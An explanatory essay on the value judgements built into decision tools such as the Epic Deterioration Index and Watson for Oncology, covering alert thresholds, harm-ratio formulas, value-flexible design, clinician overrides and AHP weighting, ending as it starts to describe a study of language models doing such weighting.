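# Reviewing and customising the values built into decision tools

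## What does it mean for a decision tool to have values built into it?

A decision tool is software that scores, ranks, recommends or decides in cases for which a professional or an organisation is responsible. Hospitals use such tools to identify patients who may be getting worse, banks use them to grade loan applicants, and courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. All of them rest partly on facts, such as how often patients with certain blood results died. They also rest on choices about what matters and how much, such as how many false alarms to accept in order to catch one more dying patient. Data can inform these choices but cannot settle them. A choice of this kind built into a tool is an embedded value judgement.

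A tool's maker is the company or body that builds and supplies it. The deploying organisation is the hospital, bank, court or agency that uses it. This organisation usually has its own normative guidelines, which are rules about what ought to happen, drawn from law, a professional code or internal policy. Since the maker settles many of the value judgements before the deploying organisation sees the tool, those judgements can differ from the organisation's guidelines without anyone noticing. Whether professionals can find the judgements, assess them and align them with their own policy depends a good deal on where in the tool the judgements are.

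### Where values enter a hospital alert

The Epic Deterioration Index is a useful example because it is widespread and researchers have studied it closely. Epic Systems, an American maker of electronic health record software, released it in 2017, and hundreds of hospitals have since adopted it, according to *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023). Every 15 minutes, the software computes a score between 0 and 100 from each inpatient's record. A higher score means a greater risk that the patient will soon get much worse, and when the score reaches a threshold, the software alerts the staff. Epic had to decide what counts as getting much worse, whereas the maker of a thermometer does not have to decide what heat is.

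Epic had to decide what counts as deterioration. It trained the model to predict either an escalation of care within 12 hours (a transfer to intensive care, or a call to one of the hospital's emergency teams) or death within 38 hours. Byrd and colleagues, who tested the index on 13,737 patients in eight Midwestern hospitals, instead used mechanical ventilation, transfer to intensive care or death, because their records did not reliably capture the emergency calls. Both definitions combine what staff do to patients with what happens to them, which is one way the choice of outcome can lead to unfairness. Neither definition identifies the patients an alert would help. When the same team read the records of 50 patients who had deteriorated, they judged 23 of 43 events clearly not preventable and another 16 unlikely to have been preventable. A hospital that wants warning of every collapse has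 reason to accept Epic's outcome, but one that wants to send its scarce intensive care staff where they can change the result would want the model to predict something else.

The index uses 31 clinical measures, according to Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*. *Augmenting existing deterioration indices with chest radiographs to predict clinical deterioration* reports that a rival index from the University of Michigan uses eight. Both include age. Whether age improves the prediction is a question of fact, but even a perfectly accurate model would not settle whether a hospital ought to let a patient's age affect who gets attention first.

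The weights, which set how much each factor counts relative to the others, are a less clear case of built-in values. In the Epic index they come from a regression, a statistical procedure that finds the weights that best predict the chosen outcome in past records. So nobody at Epic needed an opinion on how much a patient's potassium level should matter compared with their pulse. Values affect these weights mostly indirectly, through the choice of outcome. But in a tool that ranks families for social housing, whoever sets the weights is making policy, because no data set can establish how many points a disability should earn relative to a year on the waiting list.

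The judgement is easiest to see in the threshold. Epic lets each hospital set a medium threshold and a high one. Byrd and colleagues worked out what three possible settings would have meant in their hospitals. They counted each score separately, although each patient has many, and checked whether the patient deteriorated in the 12 hours after it.

| Alert at a score of | Share of true warnings caught | Share of alerts that were right | Scores to check per true case |
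|---|---|---|---|
| 37.4 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 48 |
| 63.9 | 10.8% | 8.2% | 12 |
| 68.3 | 7.9% | 10.0% | 10 |

No row is the single correct choice. The threshold in the first row catches half of the cases it should but gives staff a flood of false alarms, while the one in the last row gives them few false alarms but misses more than nine in ten cases. Stanford Hospital chose a threshold of 65, and RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, alerts above 60, as HIT Consultant (2026) reported.

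What happens after an alert depends on written rules. Gallo and colleagues explain that at Stanford the alert went to the patient's nurse and physician, who were instructed to meet, work through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive steps, though no particular step was compulsory. Patients who had chosen comfort care only were not to receive the intervention. That exclusion is a moral position about what those patients would want, and probably a good one, but it is not part of the regression model. Default settings can involve moral judgments too. DIHI, the health innovation institute at Duke University, describes an alert that pages staff when a patient's risk passes a set level, then silences further pages about that patient for six hours. The silence protects staff from alarm fatigue, but it also reflects someone's decision about how long a patient whose condition is changing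 can go without a second page.

These settings affect patients, as Stanford's threshold shows. A patient whose score peaks at 64.9 is medically almost the same as one whose score peaks at 65.0, but only the second triggers an alert. Gallo and colleagues therefore measured the alert's effect by comparing patients just below the threshold with patients just above it. They estimated that, at the threshold, the alert and the meeting that followed lowered the chance of an emergency call, a cardiac arrest or a transfer to intensive care by 10.4 percentage points. The uncertainty is wide (the 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 20.1 points), and they found no significant fall in deaths. If the estimate is roughly right, the people who chose 65 decided which patients would get that benefit.

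The effect of an alert threshold also depends on how the hospital handles the alerts. RWJBarnabas sent its alerts straight to rapid response teams, trained its clinicians and adjusted the delivery of the alerts over several years. The death rate among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*. The researchers credit the whole arrangement rather than the score alone, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of its parts. Fazelpour (2024) argues in *Disciplining Deliberation* that giving up some of one property of a machine learning model to gain another need not mean giving up the corresponding social value, because the effect depends on the organisation around the model. Lowering an alert threshold may therefore fail to improve safety on a ward with too few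 nurses to answer the extra alerts.

### How two harms become one threshold

A treatment threshold can be derived mathematically from the values behind it. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) set out the classic model in *The threshold model revisited* and credit it to Pauker and Kassirer. A doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who has the disease with probability p. There are four possible results, each with a value, or utility: treating a sick patient (U1), treating a healthy one (U2), leaving a sick patient untreated (U3) and leaving a healthy one untreated (U4). The expected value of treating is pU1 + (1 − p)U2, and the expected value of not treating is pU3 + (1 − p)U4.

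Let B be the benefit of treating someone who is sick, U1 − U3, and let H be the harm of treating someone who is not, U4 − U2. Treating is the better choice when

pB > (1 − p)H,

and a line of algebra turns this into

p > H / (H + B).

The right-hand side is the threshold. It depends only on the ratio of the two stakes, not on any medical facts about the patient.

Suppose one hospital considers missing a case nine times as bad as treating someone needlessly. Then B is 9 when H is 1, and the hospital should treat when the risk is at least 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. A second hospital considers it four times as bad, so its threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Both use the same model, which gives a patient a 15% risk. Out of 100 such patients, 15 are sick and 85 are not. By the first hospital's weighting, treating them all produces 15 × 9 = 135 units of benefit and causes 85 units of harm, so it treats. By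 the second's, the benefit is 15 × 4 = 60 units and the harm is still 85, so it does not. The hospitals decide differently even though they agree on every fact about the patient and neither has made a mistake.

The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer values from a threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a 2008 paper on how to evaluate diagnostic tests, describes a man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. From that alone, it infers that he regards a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. He may never have compared the two harms this way, and the same is true of a hospital committee that chooses a threshold because it feels about right.

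Letting the data choose a threshold also involves a value judgement. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, work through a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They rate the harm of a missed cancer at 95, of a cancer found and treated at 15, and of needless surgery at 5, figures meant to reflect the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe harm. The benefit of a correct detection is therefore 95 − 15 = 80, and the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), about 6%. A statistician who minimised the number of wrong classifications in the same data would have set it at 31%. The model misses 2 of every 100 cancers at 6% and 12 at 31%, though the higher threshold also cuts false alarms among women without cancer from 39 in 100 to 15. Minimising errors treats a missed cancer and a needless operation as equally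 bad, which hardly anyone believes. Wynants and colleagues conclude that the threshold belongs to the setting in which someone uses the model, not to the model itself, and that a health service with long waiting lists might reasonably give false alarms more weight than they did.

*The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* points out that guidelines often favour round numbers for thresholds because clinicians remember them easily, and that a round number in the wrong place leaves some patients without treatment that would have lowered their risk. Nobody weighed B against H to choose such a threshold, but a tool that uses it still has a value judgement built in, because it acts exactly as it would if someone had.

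The derivation is of limited use for deterioration alerts because it needs a real probability, which the Epic score is not. Byrd and colleagues found that the score consistently overstated risk, so a hospital that works out that it should act at a 10% risk cannot set the alert at a score of 10. It can instead use the number of false alarms for each true one. At a score of 37.4, staff check about 47 false alarms for each true one, so alerting there is better than not alerting at all only if catching one deteriorating patient in time is worth more than 47 needless checks. At a score of 68.3, the figure is nine.

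Djulbegovic and colleagues themselves identify the other limit, which is that the classic rule assumes the probability of disease and the value of the outcomes are independent. When a tool predicts the very event that treatment is supposed to prevent, such as a second blood clot or an emergency transfer, the calculation counts the event twice, once as the thing predicted and again as the harm avoided. They instead take the underlying condition as certain and ask how high the risk of the event must be to justify treatment. The new threshold is the harm of the treatment divided by the fraction of events it prevents. If a drug causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevents half of all clots, the threshold is 0.02/0.5, or 4%. But that treats a bleed and a clot as equally bad, so the new formula still contains a value judgement. For a patient who considers a bleed twice as bad as a clot,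 the harm counts double and the threshold is 8%.

### When is an algorithm value-laden?

Felicitas Kraemer, Kees van Overveld and Martin Peterson argued in 2011 that an algorithm can itself contain value judgements, and is not always just arithmetic to which doctors and hospitals bring their values. On their account, an algorithm contains an essential value judgement if designers who hold different values would, all else being equal, have a rational reason to design it differently. An algorithm that puts words in alphabetical order contains no such judgement, because there is only one right output. Neither does a program that ranks options by criteria its user has entered. Its verdict that option X is best sounds like a value judgement, but it means only that X is best by those criteria, and designers with any moral views could write the same code.

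Their main example of an algorithm that passes is software for heart scans. To estimate how much blood the heart holds, the software must separate the lighter blood from the darker muscle in the image. The border is blurred, so an engineer has to pick the brightness above which a pixel counts as blood. A different threshold gives a different volume and might change a borderline patient's diagnosis. The right threshold can't be derived from first principles, and engineers tend to choose one that looks reasonable. But a physician who fears missing a disease has reason to want the software to err towards false positives, while a scientist using it to gather statistics has reason to want it to err towards false negatives.

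The three authors hold that designers should leave such choices to users as far as possible, for instance by providing a switch between a preference for false positives and a preference for false negatives. Where that is not feasible, designers should at least make the ethical assumptions transparent and easy for users to identify. The authors do not think disclosure is enough where users could make the choice themselves.

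The test seems to me-too easy to pass for some parts of a tool and hard to apply to others.

It fits a threshold well, since two hospitals with different views of how bad a missed case is have reason to want different numbers. It fits the regression weights in the Epic index less well, because two designers who agreed on the outcome and the data would mostly want the same weights. Not everything that passes belongs on a user's control panel, and the authors accept that users may find it too hard to express an ethical view as a number before they can start work. Peterson has also proposed a different answer, which is to settle the value judgements as people should settle them in the most morally similar case without an algorithm. For a deterioration alert, that presumably means leaving the judgement to whoever already decides when a ward nurse must call the emergency team, which in many hospitals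 is set by policy rather than by each nurse's preference.

Built-in values can also be hard to identify in practice. Developers build large systems from general-purpose components that they or others wrote earlier, and a component's specification seldom includes which kind of error its author preferred to risk. A buyer can therefore confirm that the component meets its specification without learning about this preference.

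### Stated, open to review, open to change

*Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021) describes how norms that human decision-makers used to interpret case by case are now built into the system. Ethical deliberation therefore moves from the individual case to the design and deployment of the tool. Professionals who cannot see the norms miss the chance to deliberate about them.

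Ethical legibility is the degree to which the people who use or are responsible for a tool can find, understand and assess the value judgements built into it. The term is not yet settled. It appears in *Risk Models as Mediating Artifacts* (2026), a paper about a cybersecurity model that learns to recommend responses to threats. The model's training reward takes the cost of acting into account, so the model will not recommend the most drastic response when that response is too expensive. The paper accepts that this is reasonable, but warns that a security analyst may not know about it and that the analyst's organisation may have other commitments. For example, a power grid operator might want the drastic response at almost any cost. The paper's principle of ethical legibility requires the makers of an instrument to state its normative guidelines explicitly and to let professionals review them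 and organisations adapt them.

That principle combines three things a tool may offer: its value judgements are stated, they are open to review, and they can be changed. Customisation means changing a tool's value judgements after delivery without rebuilding it. Distinguishing the three is useful because a tool can offer one without the next.

Epic states what its index predicts, including the 12-hour and 38-hour figures. But *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* notes that the company has not publicly shared the model's structure, parameters or training procedure, and Byrd and colleagues add that it does not report how well the index performs by race, ethnicity, age or sex. A hospital can read the definition but has little information for judging its consequences. Byrd's team had to run the index in the background and analyse the scores itself, which would be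 demanding for a small hospital.

Users may be able to review a tool but not customise it. The basis of the National Early Warning Score, developed by the Royal College of Physicians in Britain, is openly available, so any doctor can check how the score works and challenge it. But a hospital that has committed to the common score cannot change the scoring on its own without losing the comparison with other hospitals that makes a common score useful.

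A tool can also be customisable without its values being legible, which may be the most awkward combination. Epic's customers can move both thresholds. But Byrd and colleagues observe that the best score at which to intervene remains unclear, and a hospital that picks a threshold between 0 and 100 cannot tell from that number what ratio of harms it has endorsed.

Explaining a single output is different from identifying the value judgements in a tool. Much work on transparency in machine learning aims to explain single outputs, such as why a patient's score rose (she needs more oxygen and her blood pressure has dropped). This helps the nurse at the bedside, but it concerns the patient, while the value judgements concern the policy. The two hospitals would receive the same, fully correct explanation of the score for the patient with a 15% risk, but only one would treat her.

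## Should professionals be able to see and adjust those values?

Much of the argument about whether professionals need to see and be able to change a tool's values comes from cancer care, where patients with the same tumour can reasonably want different things. Some will accept months of sickness for a chance of a longer life, while others would rather have fewer months and spend them at home. An oncologist is supposed to find out which her patient wants, and a tool that ranks the treatments before they have talked can make that harder.

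### The dispute over Watson for Oncology

IBM built Watson for Oncology with cancer doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a hospital in New York. The software took details such as age, tumour stage and test results from a patient's record, and the doctor checked them. It then listed treatments in three colours: green for recommended, amber for worth considering and red for not recommended. It ranked them by disease-free survival, the time patients live without signs that the cancer has come back. The doctor could also open the supporting studies and read about side effects. IBM could adapt the system to a country's guidelines and available drugs, but the ranking had the same aim for every patient.

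The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, objected to that fixed aim. She starts from shared decision-making, the widely accepted view that doctor and patient should choose together because the best treatment depends partly on what the patient values. Watson's ranking already contained a value that the patient had not chosen. Nothing encouraged the doctor or the patient to notice this, so the computer could seem to have worked out the right answer. McDougall thinks that discussing the patient's wishes after the list appears is too late, because the ranking ought to be based on the patient's values from the start. She asks for "value-flexible" systems, which would rank treatments according to each patient's goals. By contrast, the older idea of value-sensitive design mostly concerns values that a whole community shares.

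She describes Watson's aim as the longest possible life, but the measure was disease-free survival. A treatment can delay a cancer's return without prolonging life. The difference is easy to miss but could matter a good deal to a patient.

Ezio Di Nucci, a bioethicist at the University of Copenhagen, replied with three objections. The first was that the argument confuses artificial intelligence with machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs find patterns in data. The two are different, but this objection does little to weaken the argument, because a program made entirely of handwritten rules could rank by survival just as rigidly.

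He also objected that McDougall had overlooked personalised medicine. With enough data, machine learning might tailor its advice to the individual much more closely than doctors can now. That may well be true of predictions. Better data could show that a drug would give a particular woman eight extra months rather than four, but not whether eight months of nausea would be worth it to her. The objection is still right that machine learning doesn't require a single fixed aim. In *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, McDougall (2019) agrees that these systems bring opportunities as well as risks, and rejects the suggestion that she was predicting a technological apocalypse.

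His best objection was that she had blurred the line between advice and decisions. In an interview, DataEthics' *Bioethics professor it is about finding the middle ground*, he holds that patients should take part in decisions about their care but not in producing the evidence-based advice. He is right to the extent that a patient's hopes should not affect the estimate of how often a drug works. But a ranking contains more than evidence. The evidence shows that one drug keeps more patients free of disease and that another has milder side effects. Marking the first green and the second amber weighs those facts against each other, and the patient should have a say in that weighing.

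Di Nucci's later work comes close to accepting this. In *Ethics of medical AI*, Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela (2020) describe a continuum from doctors who give Watson's output very little weight to doctors who let it determine their decision. They argue that by choosing disease-free survival, IBM made one contested goal the default, and that goals that are easy to quantify have an unfair advantage over goals that are not. They want doctors to be able to see what counts as a good outcome in the system, which leaves little of the disagreement with McDougall.

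They also explain that Watson's published results could not settle the question because the studies measured how often its advice matched that of local experts. In an Indian study it matched in 96.4% of lung cancer cases and 81.0% of colon cancer cases, and a treatment counted as a match even if Watson had only marked it amber. Studies in South Korea found agreement of around 40%, and the hospitals involved did not adopt the system. High agreement can show that a tool is about as good as the experts, but not that it is better or that the advice from either matched what patients wanted.

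Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, propose a more suitable measure, value-congruence, which is how well the treatment a patient gets fits what she says matters to her. They borrow it from research on patient decision aids, the leaflets and programs that help people choose between treatments, and use it to estimate Watson's impact on patient autonomy. The way Watson presents its results may influence how a patient decides, and the way it produces knowledge may affect her ability to act on her decision. A hospital could compare value-congruence between patients whose doctors used the tool and patients whose doctors did not, without first settling the philosophical dispute.

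### When the aim fits and the advice does not

Even when a maker openly states its tool's aim, a doctor may not know whether to follow the tool's advice. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024) show this with an invented case in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*. Alice has advanced cancer and months to live, and she wants to be alive when her granddaughter is born in six months. Her doctor, Bob, favours chemotherapy. His software is designed to maximise quality-adjusted life-years, a measure that counts a year in poor health as less than a full year, and it recommends palliative care without giving a reason.

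The software's aim is not Alice's, so Bob might decide to ignore its advice. But a recommendation of palliative care could still suit her. The software may recommend it because patients like her suffer severely on chemotherapy, which Alice could not bear, though she would put up with moderate discomfort. Or the data may suggest that chemotherapy would not keep her alive until the birth anyway.

The reverse can happen too. Suppose a tool maximises length of life, which seems to match what Alice wants, and she would live three months without chemotherapy and five with it. The tool recommends chemotherapy, which is correct given its aim, but Alice spends her last five months ill and dies a month before the birth. She wanted to be alive for the birth, and length of life was only a rough substitute for that.

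Value-flexible design is of limited help here. A form that captured every wish of this kind would be too long to be practical, and a short one would leave out the wishes that make a patient unusual. Wishes also change. A patient who has refused further treatment may reconsider the next day when she learns that her daughter is pregnant.

Correct advice is not enough either. Muralidharan and colleagues imagine a doctor who has known a patient for thirty years and tells her to trust him because he knows what she cares about. He is correct, and she has good grounds to believe him, but he has still taken a decision that was hers. In their view, a patient is entitled to understand why a treatment fits her values, so someone has to give her reasons she can argue with.

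Their solution, a hypothetical system they call Justifiable AI, adds a second program, probably a language model, that writes out what a person would have to value for the recommendation to make sense. In Alice's case, the justification might be that chemotherapy would add only six months, with a moderate loss of comfort. Bob checks the medical claims. Alice answers that she wants the six months even with that loss of comfort, so she and Bob reject the recommendation. The proposal does not require the justification to describe how the first program actually reached its output, on the grounds that Alice needs a sound argument, not a history of the computation. That seems reasonable for Alice, but it would not be enough for a hospital that wants to know whether the tool follows its policy, because a fluent argument for each recommendation could hide a consistent preference that nobody at the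 hospital endorses.

### What a lawyer owes a client

In law, the argument for supporting professionals rather than replacing them starts from the client's vulnerability. Delacroix (2018) makes this argument in *Computer Systems Fit for the Legal Profession?*, a response to Richard and Daniel Susskind's *The Future of the Professions*. The Susskinds hold that people turn to professionals because they lack knowledge, and that they mainly need a reliable outcome. On this view, if software can supply that outcome more cheaply, there is little reason to insist on a lawyer.

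Delacroix objects that this would make lawyers no different from mountain guides. A climber may trust a guide with his life, but his sense of who he is does not usually depend on how the guide treats him. Someone accused of murder, or going through a divorce, can lose the sense of having any say in who they are, and a lawyer who treats them as just another file makes it worse. She thinks this puts moral equality at stake, meaning people's equal worth whatever their status. Lawyers therefore have a responsibility beyond winning the case, and tools should help them meet it. She makes an exception for simple matters such as parking fines. She also thinks an app that tells dismissed workers what severance pay they are owed is worth having, but she would want it to refer them to an employment lawyer or other support, since an algorithm cannot deal with everything that losing a job does to a person.

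The Susskinds accept that the professions might lose some of their moral character through automation, but they think wider access to expertise is worth that loss. Delacroix replies that well-designed tools make the trade-off unnecessary. This is probably too optimistic, because a tool that improves a lawyer's judgement does not help someone who cannot afford the lawyer. Her argument is more convincing about how tools for lawyers should work.

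One of her examples is software that predicts court decisions. A system trained on published cases predicted outcomes at the European Court of Human Rights with 79% accuracy. A firm that chooses its clients by such a score accepts that likely winners deserve its time. But the law often changes only after a series of failed cases persuades enough people that it should, and this firm would turn those cases down.

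Delacroix also worries about automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output over one's own correct judgement. In a simulated flight task, people whose computer aid missed an important event did worse than people who had no aid. She expects lawyers to be especially tempted to defer to a machine, because their problems call for value-laden interpretation and handing over that responsibility is a relief. The experiment did not involve lawyers, so her prediction is more a plausible guess than a finding.

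Her deeper worry is about fixing ethics in advance. Values change as people argue about them and apply them to new cases, but designers often assume that they can identify the relevant values, build them in and let people rely on the result. If professionals trust the software to have done this thinking for them, their values may stop changing because they no longer debate and test them, not because anyone has reached agreement. Delacroix and Wagner (2021), in *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation*, add that no formula can get our "moral sums" right, so people have to keep asking how they ought to live.

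The same objection applies to a settings menu that nobody revisits, because a law firm that enters its priorities once and never reviews them has also fixed its ethics in advance. Delacroix prefers interactive machine learning, in which users regularly correct the system and see what it learns from their corrections. This would keep lawyers thinking, but the system can also learn their bad habits.

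### Discretion moves to the designers

A lawyer with a poor tool still meets the client, but in parts of government nobody with any discretion meets the applicant. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how information technology changed large public agencies. Officials used to deal with individual applicants and had ample room for judgement, which is why scholars call them street-level bureaucrats. In some agencies these officials have disappeared, and the key people are now the system analysts and software designers.

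When software replaces officials, their discretion passes to the software's designers. Suppose a student grant depends on whether the student lives at home, and one applicant spends half of each week at her father's flat. An official would have had to decide whether that counts, but a designer who defines "living at home" for the database decides for her and every similar student at once, probably without having any of them in mind.

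Bovens and Zouridis grant that technology has brought the implementation of the law close to perfection. But they ask what should govern the designers' discretionary power, and how an agency can guarantee due process and fairness in difficult cases.

Ordinary appeals are poorly suited to challenging the values built into software. A reviewer can find an official's mistake by comparing the decision with the rule. If software applies its rule correctly, that comparison won't reveal a fault, because any fault is in how the rule was defined, by someone who never handled the case. Applicants therefore need to be able to challenge the design on appeal, and someone at the agency has to know which choices the designers made.

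If the agency bought the tool from a company, those designers do not even work for the agency. The discretion can also pass to people in another country, as it did with Watson, which doctors in New York trained. In a Thai study, Watson's advice matched that of local experts in 83% of cases. Di Nucci and colleagues report that some of the mismatches arose because the Thai oncologists preferred guidelines from outside the United States, especially for stomach cancer. These differences between the two countries' medical practice appeared in the results as disagreements between doctors and software.

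The professional who uses a decision tool remains answerable for the result. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* argues that clinicians who use a tool vouch for it, including the trade-offs built into it. They can hardly do that if they have no way to find out what the trade-offs are. The paper also argues that hospitals should give clinicians a way to pass their judgements back to the people who shape the tool.

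### The case for one setting for everyone

The case against giving professionals more room to adjust these values is serious. Organisations often adopt a common tool because their staff were treating similar people differently for no good reason. If each doctor on the same ward could choose a threshold, the treatment of the earlier patient with a 15% risk would depend on who was on duty. A hospital can at least publicly defend having a different policy from another hospital, but it could not defend differences between shifts on the same ward.

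Bias could return in the same way. Doctors might lower the threshold for patients who argue well or who remind them of their own parents, and each adjustment would look reasonable on its own. Someone would have to compare hundreds of cases to see the pattern. This objection rests on an old ideal. Delacroix, who opposes wholesale automation, acknowledges that its supporters can appeal to Aristotle, who thought the rule of law preferable to the rule of any individual.

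The objection about inconsistency does not count against letting professionals see the values. A doctor who can see a tool's threshold but not change it creates no inconsistency, and she may be the first to notice that it is wrong. Consistency also does not help patients if a shared tool's threshold is wrong, because the same error then affects all of them.

The strength of the objection to adjustment depends on whose interests are at stake. If Alice will suffer for a few more months and another patient will not, they ought to get different treatment. But when a doctor raises one patient's priority for an intensive care bed, someone else's falls, so the organisation should set that weighting for everyone, within any legal limits on its choices.

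Professionals need not lose their autonomy under such an arrangement. *Respecting Human Autonomy in Critical Care Clinical Decision Support* defines autonomy as the physician's ability to decide in line with her professional goals and values and those of the patient, rather than as freedom from influence, since decision support exists to influence decisions. By that standard, a doctor can work autonomously with a threshold she did not choose, as long as she understands it and can depart from it when it does not suit the patient.

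### When the doctor and the tool disagree

A right to override is the usual compromise between a shared tool and individual judgement. The EU's AI Act, for example, provides for human overseers who can disregard or reverse the output of a high-risk system. But professionals must still decide when to override. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, discuss this problem using an invented patient, a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut. In their example, a well-tested tool recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, would give no drugs and monitor the patient closely. Clinical guidelines leave the choice open.

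Parker could defer to the tool because of its record, but it may not take into account what she has learned by examining the patient, who seems stable and is afraid of another bleed. She could overrule it, but she might be rejecting good advice. Pozzi and colleagues mention the 2015 roller-coaster crash at Alton Towers, a British theme park, where five people were seriously injured after a human overruled a computerised safety system. They found little documentation of comparable cases in medicine. She could also ask a second doctor, but a patient with a clot may not be able to wait, and the second doctor might recommend a third treatment. None of these rules helps if Parker and the tool reach the same wrong conclusion.

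Pozzi and colleagues think Parker should first ask what the disagreement is about. The tool may have been given only the scan, or it may have all her evidence and give the earlier bleed less weight. Or the disagreement may be about values, since both recommendations are cautious but the tool's guards against the clot and Parker's guards against the bleeding.

In the earlier calculation for blood thinners, the treatment threshold rose from 4% to 8% when a bleed counted as twice as bad as a clot. A patient with a 6% risk of a clot falls between those thresholds, so a doctor and a tool that weigh bleeds differently could disagree about treatment while agreeing on every fact. The tool's accuracy might give Parker a reason to defer to it if the disagreement were about the size of the risk, but not when it is only about how bad a bleed is.

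This is perhaps the best practical argument for making the values visible. Unless Parker can find out how heavily the tool weights the harm of a bleed, she cannot tell which kind of disagreement she has with it, or whether its accuracy is relevant. Pozzi and colleagues decline to offer a standard procedure because disagreements have too many sources. That is fair, but it doesn't much help a doctor on a night shift. They suggest that Parker might settle on a short course of blood thinners, which carries a lower risk of bleeding than the full dose. That may be the right choice for this patient, but a treatment halfway between two recommendations is not always safer than either.

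A hospital could instead try to prevent such disagreements by making the tool display only the options that clinical guidelines allow. Pardoux and Kerasidou (2025), in *Compliance with Clinical Guidelines and AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, argue against this. Guidelines are recommendations, and they often fit badly when a patient has several illnesses and the treatment for one makes another worse. A clinic may also lack the new treatment that a guideline recommends, and a tool that hides every other option is then useless there.

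They would have the tool show options that depart from the guidelines, label them and explain the departure. The tool would also state what it and the guidelines are designed to maximise, such as life expectancy or quality-adjusted life expectancy. To limit automation bias, it could withhold its output until the clinician has entered her own initial view.

The proposal is theoretical, and Pardoux and Kerasidou warn that too many alerts could exhaust staff. Some rules should probably remain absolute, such as never giving penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it. Even so, the proposal answers much of the objection about inconsistency. The guideline remains a common reference point, and the hospital can store the decisions and compare them across wards or with other hospitals. If doctors repeatedly reject full-dose blood thinners for elderly patients who have bled before, the hospital can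 investigate whether the doctors are too timid or the tool gives bleeding too little weight. It could not do that with an override button that records no reasons.

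## How can value judgements be written down so that others can check them?

The simplest way to record how much one consideration counts against another is to give each a number. A weighted score multiplies each consideration by its weight and adds up the results. Suppose a hospital ranks patients for a scarce treatment by urgency and expected benefit, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Patient X scores 0.9 on urgency and 0.4 on benefit, while patient Y scores 0.5 and 0.9. If urgency has a weight of 0.6 and benefit a weight of 0.4, the totals are

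X: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70

Y: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66

and X goes first. With equal weights, X gets 0.65 and Y gets 0.70, so Y goes first, although nothing about either patient has changed.

Anyone who knows the scores can work out which weights put patient X ahead of patient Y. If w is the weight on urgency, X is ahead when 0.9w + 0.4(1 − w) is greater than 0.5w + 0.9(1 − w), which simplifies to w > 5/9, or about 0.56. A doctor who thinks Y should go first can therefore argue for a weight below 5/9. A colleague who wants to raise the weight from 0.6 to 0.8 can see that this wouldn't change the order of these two patients.

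The weights also determine how much extra urgency offsets a loss of benefit. With weights of 0.6 for urgency and 0.4 for benefit, an extra 0.2 of urgency offsets 0.3 less benefit. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the scales mean, because someone had to decide how ill a patient must be to score 0.9 for urgency. A record that gives the weights without the scales leaves out a large part of the judgement.

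Some requirements can't be written as part of a weighted sum, because enough of one good thing in the sum can outweigh any shortage of another. For example, no expected benefit of penicillin should outweigh a known allergy to it. An organisation has to write prohibitions like that as separate rules.

### Getting weights from comparisons

Few people can say offhand whether urgency should have a weight of 0.6 or 0.55. It is easier to compare two criteria at a time, as people do in the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty set out in a 1980 book. They rate how much more important one criterion is than the other, from 1 (equally important) through 5 (strongly more important) to 9 (extremely more important).

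Suppose a hospital committee decides that urgency is twice as important as benefit, benefit is three times as important as time on the waiting list, and urgency is four times as important as waiting time. Each number in this matrix compares the criterion in the row with the one in the column:

| | Urgency | Benefit | Waiting time | Resulting weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.56 |
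| Benefit | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 0.32 |
| Waiting time | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.12 |

To find the weights, the committee divides each number by the total of its column and then averages each row. The first column adds to 1.75, so the first entry for urgency becomes 1/1.75, or 0.57. The other two entries in that row become 0.60 and 0.50, so the weight for urgency is the average of the three, 0.56.

The committee's answers do not quite fit together. If urgency counts twice as much as benefit, and benefit three times as much as waiting time, urgency should count six times as much as waiting time, but the committee said four. AHP includes a check on how serious such mismatches are. For each row, the committee multiplies every entry by the weight of the criterion in its column, adds the results and divides the sum by the row's own weight. With n criteria, perfectly consistent answers give exactly n every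 time. Otherwise the average, λ, is larger than n, and here it is 3.018. The consistency index is

(λ − n) / (n − 1) = 0.018 / 2 = 0.009.

Dividing this index by 0.58, the typical index for a randomly filled matrix of three criteria, gives a consistency ratio of 0.016. This is below the usual limit of 0.1, so the committee's judgements are consistent enough. If the committee had instead said that waiting time was twice as important as urgency, its preferences would have been circular. The ratio would have been 0.63, and the committee would have had to reconsider its judgements.

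The check detects muddle but not bad values. A committee that consistently put waiting time far above urgency would pass it easily.

### Asking a language model to do the weighing

Filling in these matrices is slow, and *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models for Transparent Multi-Criteria* (Han, Benamara and Zaraté, 2026) tested whether language models could do it. The questions came from an existing legal benchmark and included whether a judge's conduct was ethically permissible. Pairs of law students chose criteria for the answers, compared the criteria and calculated weights. Their judgements were usable for 60 questions.

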